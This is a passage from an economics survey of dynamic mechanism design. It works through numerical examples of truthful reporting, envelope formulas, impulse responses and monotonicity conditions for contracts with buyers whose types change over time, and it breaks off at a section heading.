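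Insisting on strong truthfulness would therefore limit what the designer can implement here. Pavan and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent's value for an object is the product of his two types, each either 0.8 (high) or 0.5 (low). The designer could sell the object for 0.50 to an agent who reports high twice. An agent who is high in both periods values it at 0.64 and buys. An agent who was low but reported high, and is now high, values it at 0.40 and prefers to report low. No mechanism that asks only for current types can implement this rule and make both agents report truthfully in the second period.

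To get around the problem, Townsend proposed in 1988 that the designer ask the agent for his complete history of types in every period. A liar can then correct his earlier report, and the designer can specify what happens if he does. In the three-period example, she would have to give a buyer who confesses at least the 0.30 he could get by lying again. The first lie is then worth 0.80, and the one-shot check detects the problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, point out that these longer reports do not enlarge the set of achievable outcomes. They let the designer state the constraints in terms of single lies. The drawback, as Pavan and colleagues note, is that each report now has several dimensions.

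In some settings the long memory does no harm. If the agent's past signals matter only through one number that follows a Markov process, such as his current estimate of an unknown value, the designer can treat that number as his type. Pavan and colleagues also describe settings in which a report made after the first period affects only that period's quantity and payment. The agent then faces a separate one-period problem each time, and his earlier lies do not change its solution. In the three-period example, the long memory mattered because the second report changed the terms of the third period.

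### Hidden actions and hidden savings

So far the agent has chosen only what to report. If he also takes actions the designer cannot see, he can adjust them to fit his lies. Suppose in the two-period example a high buyer can train the staff who use the good, at a private cost of 0.15. Training keeps his probability of a high value in the second period at 0.8, and without it the probability falls to 0.7. The table gives his expected utility under the truthful contract.

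| | He trains his staff | He does not |
|---|---|---|
| He reports high | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| He reports low | 1.60 | 1.625 |

If he reports honestly, his best choice is to train. Reporting low gains him nothing if he still trains, but it gains him 0.025 if he also stops training. The lie reduces his gain from having a high value next period from 2 to 1.25, which is too little to justify training. A designer who checked the reports and the training separately would miss this joint deviation.

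*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* gives the general form of the test, in which a mechanism is incentive compatible if it meets two requirements. First, after every report, true or false, the agent must be willing to take the recommended action if he intends to be truthful and obedient afterwards. Second, reporting truthfully and taking the recommended actions must be worth at least as much to him as any reporting plan combined with the best private actions for that plan.

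The agent's past actions are also private and may affect what he learns later, so in the paper's direct mechanism he reports his complete private history, including those actions. Even if types are Markov, having him report only his current type requires a further condition, under which any plan of false histories leads to the same distribution of outcomes as some plan that misreports only current types.

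Secret saving raises the same problem when an agent wants steady consumption, as in the insurance models. It does not help the buyer in the running example, who does not care when he pays. Suppose an agent's utility in each of two periods is the square root of his consumption, and honesty lets him consume 4 in each period, for a total utility of 4. A lie that gives him 9 now and nothing later yields a utility of 3 if he cannot save. If he can secretly save half, he consumes 4.5 in each period and his utility is 4.24, so he prefers to lie. After such a lie, his wealth also differs from that of an honest agent with the same record, so he is no longer willing to make the same choices.

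### The revelation principle over time

This analysis considers only truthful direct mechanisms, which the revelation principle justifies. The principle also holds over many periods when agents take actions as well as report information. In each period of a direct mechanism, an agent confidentially reports what he has newly learned and done, and the designer recommends an action to him. Any equilibrium outcome of any other communication system is also an outcome of a direct mechanism in which agents report honestly and follow the recommendations. Under the principle, only agents who have been honest so far need to do this, so it establishes on-path truthfulness but not strong truthfulness.

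Sugaya and Wolitzky trace the result to Forges as well as Myerson, and they give an intuitive proof. In it, each agent has a personal assistant who handles all his communication with the original mechanism. He controls the assistant's instructions, so he may as well tell the assistant the truth. The designer then takes over the assistants and keeps their instructions unchanged. Because the agent can no longer alter them, he has fewer ways to deviate, and honesty remains optimal.

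That argument works for Nash equilibrium, which allows irrational behaviour after events that should never happen. Sugaya and Wolitzky ask whether the principle survives if agents must also behave rationally after such events. In finite games it does when there is only one agent, or when agents have private information but take no hidden actions. It survives with one agent because the unexpected events he has to respond to follow his own deviations, so we can replace his behaviour there with his best response without changing anyone else's incentives.

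The revelation principle can fail when several agents have private information and take hidden actions. The designer may need one agent to punish another, but the first will do so only if he believes the second took a particular action. If the second expects punishment, he will not report that action honestly. Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this by adding one message with which the designer promises an agent that she will almost certainly ignore his later reports.

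### When the designer cannot commit

The revelation principle also assumes that the designer keeps to her rules after she has learned the agent's type. In the earlier example, the seller cannot commit to her second-period offer, and the buyer's type never changes. A high buyer can gain 3 in total by claiming to be low, so the seller must let him gain 3 by telling the truth. She can do this by cutting the first-period price of the 3-unit package from 8 to 6. A low buyer has no reason to take this package, because it is worth exactly 6 to him. The seller's expected profit is 4.75, compared with 5 if she could commit to repeating the one-sale menu.

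With a third period, the seller must give the high buyer much more to report truthfully. The high buyer now gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 by claiming to be low, so the seller has to lower the price of 3 units to 4. A low buyer would take that offer, gain 2 and refuse everything afterwards. The seller could prevent this by making the high package 5 units for 10, but that is 2 units more than the efficient quantity.

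The agent is reluctant to report truthfully when his report reveals his type to the designer. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, therefore let the agent report his type privately to the mechanism, which then produces a public message and an allocation. The designer observes the message but not the report. She can commit to the rules of the current period but not to those of later periods.

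The designer can limit herself to mechanisms in which the message is a belief, namely the probabilities she should assign to the agent's possible types after seeing the message. The allocation depends on the agent's report only through this belief. These mechanisms can achieve any equilibrium outcome of the larger game, with an agent who always takes part and always reports truthfully.

In the seller's case, the mechanism could issue the same message for every low report and for half of the high reports. A seller who saw this message would believe that the buyer is high with probability 1/3. Her best menu in the next period would offer the low type 1.5 units instead of 2, and a high buyer would keep a rent of 1.5. After the other message, she would know that the buyer is high, and he would keep no rent.

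The designer's problem then has the usual truth-telling and participation constraints, plus two more. Her later beliefs must average to her initial belief. And each later mechanism must be the best one for her given her belief at that time, because she cannot commit to anything else. Doval and Skreta extend the result to types that follow a Markov process, provided each period's payoffs depend only on that period's allocation and the agent's current type.

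Earlier work concluded that a seller with one durable good and two periods to sell it should post prices, but it considered only mechanisms whose output reveals the buyer's report to the seller. Doval and Skreta find that, with the wider class of mechanisms, she can earn strictly more by rationing, meaning that a buyer may not get the good even though he is willing to pay.

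## How much rent truthfulness costs: the envelope formula and impulse responses

In the two-period example, the high buyer's rent of 1.75 came from comparing him with the low buyer. Many papers instead assume a continuum of types, where the buyer's value can be any number in an interval. Comparing each type with types arbitrarily close to him then gives one formula for every type's rent. The formula contains quantities but no payments, so the designer can calculate the cost of truthful reporting before setting any prices.

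### The slope of onward utility

In a single sale, let V(θ) be the utility of a truthful buyer whose value per unit is θ. The static envelope formula is

V′(θ) = q(θ), and therefore V(θ) = V(lowest type) + ∫ q(s) ds

with the integral running from the lowest type up to θ. If the buyer's value rises slightly, he gains that amount on every unit he already buys. He could also change his report, but near the best report a small change makes almost no difference. The formula is the continuous version of the earlier rule that the high buyer's rent equals the gap between the types times the low type's quantity.

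Now suppose there are two periods. A buyer of type θ₁ reports r in the first and tells the truth in the second. Let F(θ₂|θ₁) be the probability that his next type is at most θ₂, and f(θ₂|θ₁) the density. His expected utility is

θ₁q₁(r) − p₁(r) + δ ∫ U₂(θ₂|r) f(θ₂|θ₁) dθ₂

If truth is optimal, the slope of his onward utility in θ₁ is again the direct effect of a higher type with the report held fixed. This effect has two parts. He values today's quantity more, which contributes q₁. He also expects different types next period, which changes the weights f in the integral. Integrating by parts turns the change in these weights into a change in F multiplied by the slope of U₂. By the static formula, the slope of U₂ is the last period's quantity q₂. The result, which Battaglini and Lamba (2019), in the supplement to *Optimal dynamic contracting*, use for two periods, is

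U₁′(θ₁) = q₁(θ₁) + δ ∫ q₂(θ₂|θ₁) × [−∂F(θ₂|θ₁)/∂θ₁] dθ₂

The bracketed term is how quickly the chance that the next type exceeds θ₂ rises with today's type. In the two-type example, the corresponding number was 0.6.

With more periods the same step repeats. Segal and Toikka (2007), in *Revenue Equivalence, Profit Maximization, and Transparency in Dynamic Mechanisms*, write the slope of onward utility today as today's marginal utility plus the discounted slope next period, weighted by −∂F/∂θ. Substituting each period's slope into the one before it gives the dynamic envelope formula:

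slope of onward utility in θₜ = E[ Σₛ δˢ⁻ᵗ × I(t,s) × (marginal utility of type in period s) ]

The sum runs over periods s from the current period t onward. When the buyer values each unit at θ, the marginal utility of type in period s is that period's quantity. The weight I(t,s) is the impulse response, the effect of a small change in the type in period t on the type in period s. It equals 1 when s = t.

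### Impulse responses

For one step of a Markov process, the impulse response is

I(θ₁, θ₂) = −[∂F(θ₂|θ₁)/∂θ₁] / f(θ₂|θ₁)

Suppose a buyer's next value turns out to be at the 30th percentile of the values he could have had. The impulse response is how much the value at that percentile would change per unit increase in his value today. Over several steps, it is the product of the impulse responses at each step.

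The simplest case is an autoregressive process of order one, or AR(1), in which the next value is a constant plus φ times the current value plus a random shock. If the shock has distribution function G and density g, then F(θ₂|θ₁) = G(θ₂ − constant − φθ₁), so ∂F/∂θ₁ = −φg and f = g. The impulse response is φ after one period and φˢ after s periods, regardless of the shocks.

As a continuous counterpart of the running example, let the buyer's first value be equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3, and let

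θ₂ = 1 + 0.6θ₁ + ε

where ε is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The second value then also lies between 2 and 3. The coefficient 0.6 matches the two-type example, where a high buyer's expected next value is 2.8 and a low buyer's is 2.2. If the process continued, the impulse response would be 0.36 after two periods and about 0.01 after nine.

For other processes, the response depends on the random shocks to the value. If each new value is the old one multiplied by a random factor, the response is the product of all the factors so far, so a buyer whose value has doubled has an impulse response of 2.

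For two periods, this ratio is Baron and Besanko's informativeness measure. Segal and Toikka also explained the designer's distortions by informativeness, but they rejected that reading in their 2014 paper with Pavan. The paper's example is a second type that equals the first plus normally distributed noise with mean zero. The first type is more informative about the second when the noise has a smaller variance, but the impulse response is 1 for every variance.

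Correlation is also a poor guide to an agent's rent, which depends on how much a change in his first value changes his later values, not on how well those values can be forecast. Suppose his value follows a random walk, meaning that each period adds an independent shock to the last value, and the shocks have the same variance as the first value. The correlation between the first value and the hundredth is only 0.1, yet an extra unit of value at the start still adds a full unit in period 100. An agent with a higher first value therefore expects every later value to be higher by the same amount.

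### Rewriting types as independent shocks

The derivation above assumed that the next type has a density that varies smoothly with the current one. A general proof cannot assume this. It also cannot assume that the designer's rules are smooth, because her best rules may contain jumps. The standard envelope theorem for arbitrary choices instead requires the agent's utility to vary smoothly with his true type for every fixed plan of reports.

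Pavan and colleagues show how this can fail. A buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 and never changes, and the seller delivers one good in the second period. The buyer gets it for 0.5 if he reports the same value in both periods and that value is at least 0.5. Otherwise he gets nothing and pays nothing. The mechanism is truthful. But the buyer could plan to report 0.8 in the first period and his true value in the second. He would gain 0.3 if his value is exactly 0.8 and nothing otherwise, because his reports would disagree. His utility from this plan jumps at 0.8, so it has no slope there.

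The remedy is to describe the agent's private information as a first type followed by shocks that are independent of it and of one another. Eső and Szentes (2007) introduced this method to mechanism design in a two-period model of auctions. Any type process can be written this way. For example, let ε be the percentile of the second type in its distribution given the first type. Then ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the second type is θ₂ = Z(θ₁, ε).

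The proof then runs as follows.

1. The designer asks for the first type and, later, for the shock instead of the second type. She computes the second type from the two reports and applies her original rules.
2. Consider only an agent who may lie about his first type but reports the shock truthfully. Every such plan was also available under the original rules, where he would report r first and Z(r, ε) afterwards. Since truth was optimal there, it is still optimal among these plans.
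3. Hold the first report r fixed and change the true type. The later reports depend only on r and ε, so the quantities and payments stay the same. Only the agent's values for those quantities change, and they change smoothly.
4. The slope of his utility is therefore q₁ + δE[(∂Z/∂θ₁) × q₂]. The derivative of Z is the impulse response.

In the seller's mechanism above, the buyer has no shock to report because his value never changes. A buyer who reports 0.8 always gets the good for 0.5, and his utility is his true value minus 0.5, without the earlier jump.

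In the AR(1) example, a buyer of type 2.5 who reports 2.6 and then reports the true shock overstates his second value by 0.06. He lies in both periods, so these plans are not one-shot deviations. Ruling them out gives a condition that every truthful mechanism must meet. Checking that no lie is profitable is a separate step, and Pavan and colleagues note that the shock form is less useful there because it can destroy the Markov property. Their conditions also limit how strongly later types may respond to earlier ones. For an AR(1) process over an infinite horizon, δ|φ| must be below 1.

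Eső and Szentes also concluded that the formula gives the agent's rent when the designer can see the shocks herself, because its derivation doesn't involve lies about the shocks. If the agent reports truthfully under the same allocation rule whether or not she sees the shocks, her expected payments are the same in both cases. The agent earns rent only on what he knew when he signed the contract. Seeing the shocks can still help the designer, because it may let her use allocation rules under which the agent would otherwise lie.

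### Building the payments

Given an allocation rule, the envelope formula also supplies payments. Let R be the agent's rent in a period, found by adding up the slopes of onward utility from the lowest type to his own. Pavan, in a survey written for the 2015 World Congress of the Econometric Society, *Dynamic Mechanism Design: Robustness and Endogenous Types*, sets today's payment as

payment = value of today's quantity − today's R + discounted expected R next period

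The agent then keeps exactly R from today onward. These payments remove any first-order gain from small lies. Whether they also deter large lies depends on the quantities, which the next section covers.

In the AR(1) example without discounting, suppose the seller supplies her optimal quantities, q₁ = 2θ₁ − 3 in the first period and q₂ = θ₂ − 0.6(3 − θ₁) in the second. The slope of first-period onward utility is q₁ plus 0.6 times the expected q₂, or 2.72θ₁ − 3.48. The table shows the resulting contract for three possible first-period reports.

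| First report | First-period terms | Second-period quantity | Second-period payment | Rent over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 unit for 2.31 | θ₂ − 0.6 | θ₂²/2 + 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2 units for 4.66 | θ₂ − 0.3 | θ₂²/2 + 1.4 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 3 units for 7.61 | θ₂ | θ₂²/2 + 2 | 3.32 |

A buyer whose first value is 2.5 gets 0.34 in the first period and expects 0.98 in the second, for a total rent of 1.32. If he instead reported either 2 or 3 and told the truth afterwards, he would get about 1.03.

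Pavan and colleagues prove that, with a single agent, the present values of any two sets of truthful payments for the same allocation rule differ by the same constant on almost every path of types. After any first report, the quantities determine the slope of the second-period utility, and therefore the second-period payments up to a constant. That constant may vary with the first report, but the first-period price must then offset it. In the example, a buyer whose values are 2.5 and then 2.7 pays 9.71 in total under every truthful contract with these quantities that leaves the lowest type no rent, so the seller can choose only how to split that total between the periods.

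The dynamic result is modeled on Myerson's 1981 revenue equivalence theorem, in which the allocation rule of a static mechanism determines the seller's expected revenue up to a constant. The dynamic result does not hold with two types. Under the truthful contract in the running example, a buyer who reports high and then low pays 8.85 + 4 = 12.85. If the seller instead sells him the right to produce for himself, he pays 11.25 and then spends 2 on producing 2 units, for a total of 13.25. A buyer who is high twice spends 15.85 under the first contract and 15.75 under the sale. Both arrangements are truthful, with the same quantities and the same average cost to the buyer of 15.25 after a high first report, but the totals on each path differ. The gap between types 2 and 3 leaves some constraints slack, so the seller can rearrange payments. With a continuum of types, some type is always close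 enough to exploit such a change.

### Surplus minus rent

The designer's expected profit is the expected surplus minus the agent's expected rent. A steeper onward utility at some first type θ₁ raises the rent of every type above it. Let F₁ and f₁ be the distribution function and density of the first type. A share 1 − F₁(θ₁) of buyers lies above θ₁, and averaging over all first types gives

expected rent = rent of the lowest type + E[ (1 − F₁(θ₁))/f₁(θ₁) × U₁′(θ₁) ]

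The designer leaves the lowest type nothing and replaces U₁′ with the envelope formula. Her profit then depends only on the allocation rule. Economists call the resulting objective virtual surplus. With a cost of q²/2, each quantity appears in its own separate term, so she can choose each one on its own:

qₜ = θₜ − [(1 − F₁(θ₁))/f₁(θ₁)] × I(1,t)

or zero if this is negative. The efficient quantity is θₜ, so the second term is the distortion. This calculation rules out only small lies and assumes that the lowest type is the one most tempted to refuse. Both assumptions hold in the AR(1) example.

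There, (1 − F₁)/f₁ is 3 − θ₁. A buyer whose first value is 2 gets 1 unit less than the efficient quantity in the first period and 0.6 less in the second. If the process went on, he would get about 0.01 less in period ten. A buyer whose first value is 3 always gets the efficient quantity, because no buyer has a higher first value and so no one's rent depends on what he receives.

Even in the tenth period, the ratio (1 − F₁)/f₁ depends only on the first type. At signing, the agent knows his current value better than the designer does, but neither knows the later shocks. The designer therefore distorts later quantities only to the extent that they affect the rent the agent earns from knowing his first type. For an AR(1) process, each period's quantity depends only on the first and current reports, as Besanko found in 1985.

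A negative impulse response reverses the distortion. Suppose the buyer consumes only in the second period, when his value is 2.5 + sε. The shock ε is uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2, and s, which he knows at signing, is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. A higher s makes his value more variable without changing its average. The impulse response is ε, which is negative when his value is below 2.5. The formula gives the quantity 2.5 + 2(s − 1)ε. A buyer with s = 1 therefore gets 2.5 units whatever his value, which is more than the efficient quantity when his value is low and less when it is high. This fixed quantity is unattractive to buyers with more variable values, who prefer a quantity that varies with their value. Courty and Li were the first to find upward distortions of this kind.

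The distortion may also vanish at both ends of the range of later types. In one example from Pavan and colleagues, both types lie between 0 and 1, and a higher first type tilts the density of the second toward higher values. The impulse response is 0.5 when the second type is 0.5 and falls to zero when it is 0 or 1, so buyers at those two ends get the efficient quantity and those in between get less.

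### Two types: Battaglini's rule

With two types, the same trade-off between surplus and rent distorts the quantity only while the buyer has reported a low value in every period, including the current one. From the first report of a high value onward, the quantity is efficient.

Battaglini explains the size of the distortion by tracing the effect of a small increase in quantity backwards through time. Suppose the seller raises the quantity for a buyer who reports low for the t-th time in a row by a small amount x. A high buyer's rent then rises by x, as in a single sale. One period earlier, the seller can raise the price for a low report by only Pr(high|low) × x, while a high buyer who claims to be low expects Pr(high|high) × x in extra rent. His gain from lying therefore rises by the difference, which is 0.6x in the example. Each further step back multiplies the effect by 0.6, so a high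 buyer's first-period rent rises by 0.6ᵗ⁻¹ × x.

The seller pays this extra rent with probability 0.5, the chance that the buyer starts out high. She gains surplus of (2 − q)x if the buyer has been low in all t periods, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ⁻¹. Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal cost gives

q = 2 − (0.6/0.8)ᵗ⁻¹

The second-period quantity is 2 − 0.6/0.8 = 1.25, as in the truthful contract. Here 0.6 is Pr(high|high) − Pr(high|low), and 0.8 is Pr(low|low). In general, the distortion is the ratio of these two terms multiplied by the gap between the two values and by the initial odds of a high type. The discount factor does not appear because it reduces the later surplus and the later rent in the same proportion.

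| Period | Quantity after nothing but low reports | Shortfall from the efficient 2 units | Probability of this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 0.075 | 0.067 |

The shortfall in period ten is 0.75⁹, or about 0.075. Multiplying it by the probability of the path gives an expected shortfall of about 0.005. In a footnote with the same probabilities, Battaglini puts the expected inefficiency at 0.03779 times the gap between the types after ten periods and at 5.05 × 10⁻¹² after fifty. Neither figure follows from his formula. The second comes from raising 0.75 to the power 50 instead of 49. The same error would give 0.003779 for ten periods, so the printed figure also seems to have a misplaced decimal point. These errors don't affect his conclusion that the distortion fades quickly.

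### Why one high report ends the distortion

A high buyer's rent depends on what he could get by claiming to be low, and therefore on the quantities that follow a low report. Quantities that follow a high report do not affect this rent, so the seller makes them efficient and collects the extra surplus through the price. She does this in every later period, even when the buyer's value is low again. In a three-period contract, a buyer who reports low, high and then low gets 2 units in the third period, whereas one who reports low three times gets 1.44.

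The contract therefore always depends on early reports, although the buyer's type depends only on the last one. Two buyers who have both reported low for the past twenty periods can still receive different quantities because one of them reported high in the period before that. The seller needs to remember only whether the buyer has ever reported high.

Impulse responses give the same result. In the example, let the shock ε be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A buyer who is high today stays high if ε is above 0.2, and one who is low today becomes high if ε is above 0.8.

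| Shock | Next value if he is high today | Next value if he is low today | Effect of today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| above 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If a low buyer becomes high, the shock was above 0.8, so he would also be high now if he had been high before. His earlier type no longer affects his future, so a high buyer who had pretended to be low would now be in the same position as an honest one. If a low buyer stays low, the shock was below 0.8. In three quarters of those cases, a high buyer would have stayed high, so the average effect is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Pavan and colleagues use this two-type impulse response to explain both of Battaglini's findings. The distortion is multiplied by 0.75 with each further low report, so it fades.

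The table also shows why the result on observable shocks needs a continuum of first types. Suppose the seller could see ε in the second period. After a low report, she would supply 2 units if ε was below 0.2 and 3 if it was above 0.8, since neither quantity adds to a liar's gain, but only 1 unit in between. A low buyer whose value stays low would still receive 1.25 units on average, but the high buyer's rent would fall from 1.75 to 1.60, and the seller's profit would rise from about 5.26 to 5.30.

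### Rent over a long relationship

A buyer who is high at the start earns a rent equal to the sum of the quantities on the all-low path, each weighted by a power of 0.6. Without discounting, this rent is 3.15 over ten periods and never exceeds 3.18, however long the relationship lasts. If types never changed, the rent over ten periods would be 10.

In the ten-period example, the seller loses about 2.03 to rent and distorted supply, out of the 32.5 in profit she could earn if she could see the buyer's type. With constant types she would lose 7.5. Battaglini proves that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the seller's average profit approaches the full efficient surplus and the buyer's average utility approaches zero. This holds whenever types are imperfectly correlated over time, even if the correlation is negative. The buyer can forecast his type in the distant future hardly better than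 the seller can, so she has to pay him rent only for the early periods, where his forecast is better.

A buyer who turns high later has a higher onward utility from that point than one who is high at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no last period, under the contract in which a low buyer always expects zero, onward utility is 2.67 for a buyer who first reports high in period one and 4.22 for one who first does so in period ten. By period ten the low terms are close to efficient, so a high buyer has more to gain from claiming to be low, and the seller must give him more utility to report truthfully. If she sells the buyer the right to produce when he first reports high, as Battaglini's contract allows, her asking price falls over time even though the right is worth the same to a high buyer in every period.

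### More than two types

The distortion need not fade under other processes. If a high value were permanent, so that Pr(high|high) = 1, the ratio in Battaglini's formula would equal 1. A buyer who kept reporting low would get the same reduced quantity forever, although this path would become less likely over time.

With more than two values, distortions can even grow. Pavan's survey works through a two-period case in which the first value is high or low and may then rise by one step, stay the same or fall by one step. Using the running example's values, suppose a buyer who starts at 3 moves up with probability 0.3, stays with probability 0.5 and moves down with probability 0.2, while for a buyer who starts at 2 these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. At any given second-period value, the impulse response after a low start is the difference between the two buyers' chances of ending above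 that value, divided by the low starter's chance of ending exactly at it.

| Second value after starting at 2 | Impulse response | Efficient quantity | Quantity supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.3/0.3 = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first-period shortfall for the low type is 1 unit, so the distortion grows after two of the three possible moves and stays the same after the third. A buyer who rises from 2 to 3 now receives half the efficient quantity, whereas under Battaglini's rule he would receive all of it. The results differ because a buyer who started at 3 could have risen to 4. A report of 3 therefore no longer removes the difference between a buyer who started at 2 and reported honestly and one who started at 3 and lied. If both buyers had the same chances of moving up, staying and moving down, the value would follow a random walk,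 every impulse response would be 1, and the shortfall would be 1 unit in both periods.

Pavan and colleagues show that one part of Battaglini's result holds for any finite number of types. If a higher type today makes higher types tomorrow more likely, the distortion ends for good once a buyer reaches the highest type. With many types, however, few buyers ever reach the top, so this part of the rule matters less. Battaglini and Lamba show that as the steps between types shrink, the quantities in the finite model converge to those in the continuous formula.

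## When ruling out small lies is enough, and when it is not

The optimal contracts so far came from the first-order approach, which means solving the designer's problem with only the constraints against small or neighbouring lies and checking the others afterwards. With two types the check is short, because the buyer can only lie by reporting the other type. With three types or a continuum, the buyer can also tell large lies.

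### The exact condition

Suppose a buyer whose true type in some period is θ reports r, then tells the truth in every later period. His report sets today's quantity and changes the record on which later quantities depend. Let his weighted supply, W(θ, r), be the expected sum of today's and later quantities, each discounted and multiplied by the impulse response of that period's type to today's. With the report held at r, W(θ, r) is the slope of his onward utility in his true type. When he is honest, so that r = θ, the envelope formula gives W(θ, θ) as the slope of his onward utility from truthful reporting.

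Pavan and colleagues prove that, in a Markov setting, some payments make an allocation rule truthful if and only if, after every truthful history and for every pair of types θ and r,

∫ [W(s, s) − W(s, r)] ds ≥ 0

where s runs from r to θ. They call this condition integral monotonicity.

The proof uses a short lemma about the loss a buyer suffers by reporting a fixed type r instead of his true type. A buyer whose true type is r loses nothing. As the true type s moves from r to θ, the loss changes at the rate W(s, s) − W(s, r), which is the slope of utility from truthful reporting minus the slope of utility from reporting r. The integral of this rate from r to θ is the loss for a buyer of type θ. Truthful reporting is optimal exactly when this loss is nonnegative for every true type and every report.

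The lemma requires both utilities to vary without jumps as the true type changes. In a single sale this is immediate. Over many periods, a liar may also adapt his later reports, and his utility can then jump, as in an earlier example. Under the Markov assumption, if a mechanism is truthful, honesty is still optimal after a lie, so the envelope formula also applies to the liar, with the quantities that follow his false report. Conversely, payments built from the formula remove the gains from small lies after truthful histories and, under the same assumption, after histories that contain lies. Integral monotonicity then rules out any single lie followed by honest reports, and the one-shot deviation principle extends this to all reporting strategies.

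The AR(1) example of the previous section shows the condition at work. The seller there supplies q₁ = 2θ₁ − 3 and q₂ = θ₂ − 0.6(3 − θ₁). A buyer of type θ who reports r has an expected second value of 1 + 0.6θ, so

W(θ, r) = 2.36r + 0.36θ − 3.48

The integrand is 2.36(s − r), so the loss from the lie is 1.18(θ − r)². A buyer of type 2.5 who reports 2 or 3 therefore loses about 0.30, which is, up to rounding, the difference between the 1.32 and 1.03 found earlier. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the report and the true type, so small lies lose the buyer very little.

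### Why "more for higher types" no longer settles the matter

In a single sale, W(θ, r) equals the quantity q(r) for every true type θ. Adding the condition for type θ reporting r to the condition for type r reporting θ gives the earlier rule that the higher type must get at least as much as the lower type. If quantities never fall as the type rises, the integrand always has the right sign, so the simple test is also sufficient.

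With several periods, the same addition gives only

∫ [W(s, θ) − W(s, r)] ds ≥ 0

for θ above r. One report now moves the allocation in many periods, and the condition restricts only a weighted total of the changes, averaged over the types between r and θ. A higher report may reduce supply in some periods if it raises supply enough in others. In the AR(1) example, with the second-period rule unchanged, first-period supply could fall by up to 0.36 units for each unit of reported type, and the buyer would still tell the truth.

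The condition is also hard to check directly, because the weights in the average depend on the true type. Pavan and colleagues therefore give four conditions that are easier to verify. Each condition in the table implies the ones above it, and all of them imply integral monotonicity.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Single crossing | For each true type, the truth brings at least as much weighted supply as any lower report and at most as much as any higher report |
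| Average monotonicity | For each true type, weighted supply never falls as the report rises |
| Ex post monotonicity | The same holds along every path of later types, and decisions do not affect how types evolve |
| Strong monotonicity | The quantity in every period never falls as any present or past report rises. Decisions do not affect types, a higher type today makes higher types later more likely, and higher types value extra units more |

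Most solved models satisfy strong monotonicity. In the formula for optimal supply, the distortion is the product of (1 − F₁)/f₁ and an impulse response. If neither factor rises with the reported types, quantities rise with every report, as strong monotonicity requires. The AR(1) process meets the condition on the second factor because its impulse responses are constants.

The earlier example of Courty and Li's case satisfies ex post monotonicity but not strong monotonicity. The first type s changes only how variable the second-period value, 2.5 + sε, will be. Suppose the buyer's value turns out to be 2.3. He gets 2.5 units if he reported s = 1 and 2.3 units if he reported s = 2, so a higher report reduces his supply, which violates strong monotonicity. But supply is weighted by the impulse response, which is negative when the value is below 2.5, so the smaller quantity gives a larger weighted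 supply. When the value is above 2.5, the weight is positive and supply rises with the report. Weighted supply therefore rises with the report on every path, as ex post monotonicity requires, and the contract is truthful.

Auctions of goods whose value bidders learn only through use need the still weaker average condition. In the model of Pavan and colleagues, a seller auctions one unit in every period, and a bidder's value changes only after he wins. Decisions therefore affect types, which already rules out the two strongest conditions. A higher bid today makes him more likely to win today, but a bad experience lowers his value and with it his chance of winning later. On some paths, a higher bid therefore leads to fewer later wins. On average over what he may learn, however, a higher bid brings each of his wins forward, so his expected discounted consumption rises. Every impulse response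 in this model is 1, so expected discounted consumption equals the weighted supply, and average monotonicity holds.

### Three types: a contract that fails

With finitely many types, the usual first-order approach requires only that the lowest type be willing to take part and that no type gain by claiming to be the next lower one. Battaglini and Lamba call the resulting contract first-order optimal and prove that it is truthful if its quantities are strongly monotone. They also show that every standard case in which the approach works has this property, including independent types, constant types, two types and AR(1) processes.

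With as few as three types, ruling out small lies may not be enough. Suppose a buyer values each unit at 6, 5 or 4 (high, middle or low) over two periods without discounting. His value stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Battaglini and Lamba use this process. The first value is high with probability 0.1, middle with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.8. Supplying q units costs q²/2 as before, so the efficient quantity equals the value. The first-order optimal contract supplies the following quantities.

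| First report | First-period supply | Second period, value low | Second period, value middle | Second period, value high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 3.75 | 3.76 | 5 | 6 |
| middle | 4 | 4 | 4.06 | 6 |
| high | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Within each row, second-period supply rises with the value, so no buyer gains from any lie in the second period. The next table gives a buyer's expected utility over both periods for each first-period report shown, if he tells the truth in the second period.

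| True first value | He reports high | He reports middle | He reports low |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 14.40 | 14.40 | 14.95 |
| middle | 4.15 | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| low | −5.25 | −0.45 | 0 |

No buyer gains by reporting the type just above or just below their own, but a high buyer gains 0.55 by skipping the middle type and reporting low.

In a single sale, neighbouring constraints and rising quantities would rule out a profitable two-step lie. If a high buyer does not gain from reporting one step down, and a middle buyer does not gain from the next step, then the high buyer cannot gain from taking both steps, because the second is worth even less to him than to the middle buyer. Here the second step is worth more to the high buyer, because it raises the quantity the middle type receives in the second period from 4.06 to 5.

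A middle buyer is indifferent between reporting middle and reporting low. In the first period, the high buyer values each unit at 1 more than the middle buyer does. In the second, his probability of having a high value is 0.85 greater than the middle buyer's, and having a high value rather than a middle one is then worth an amount equal to the quantity supplied to the middle type.

- If both report middle, the high buyer's advantage is 4 + 0.85 × 4.06 = 7.45.
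- If both report low, it is 3.75 + 0.85 × 5 = 8.00.

The difference, 0.80δ − 0.25, is his gain from the lie, where δ is the discount factor. He loses 0.25 today and gains 0.80 next period. The contract induces truthful reporting if δ is below about 0.31 and fails to if δ is higher.

### Where the 5 units come from

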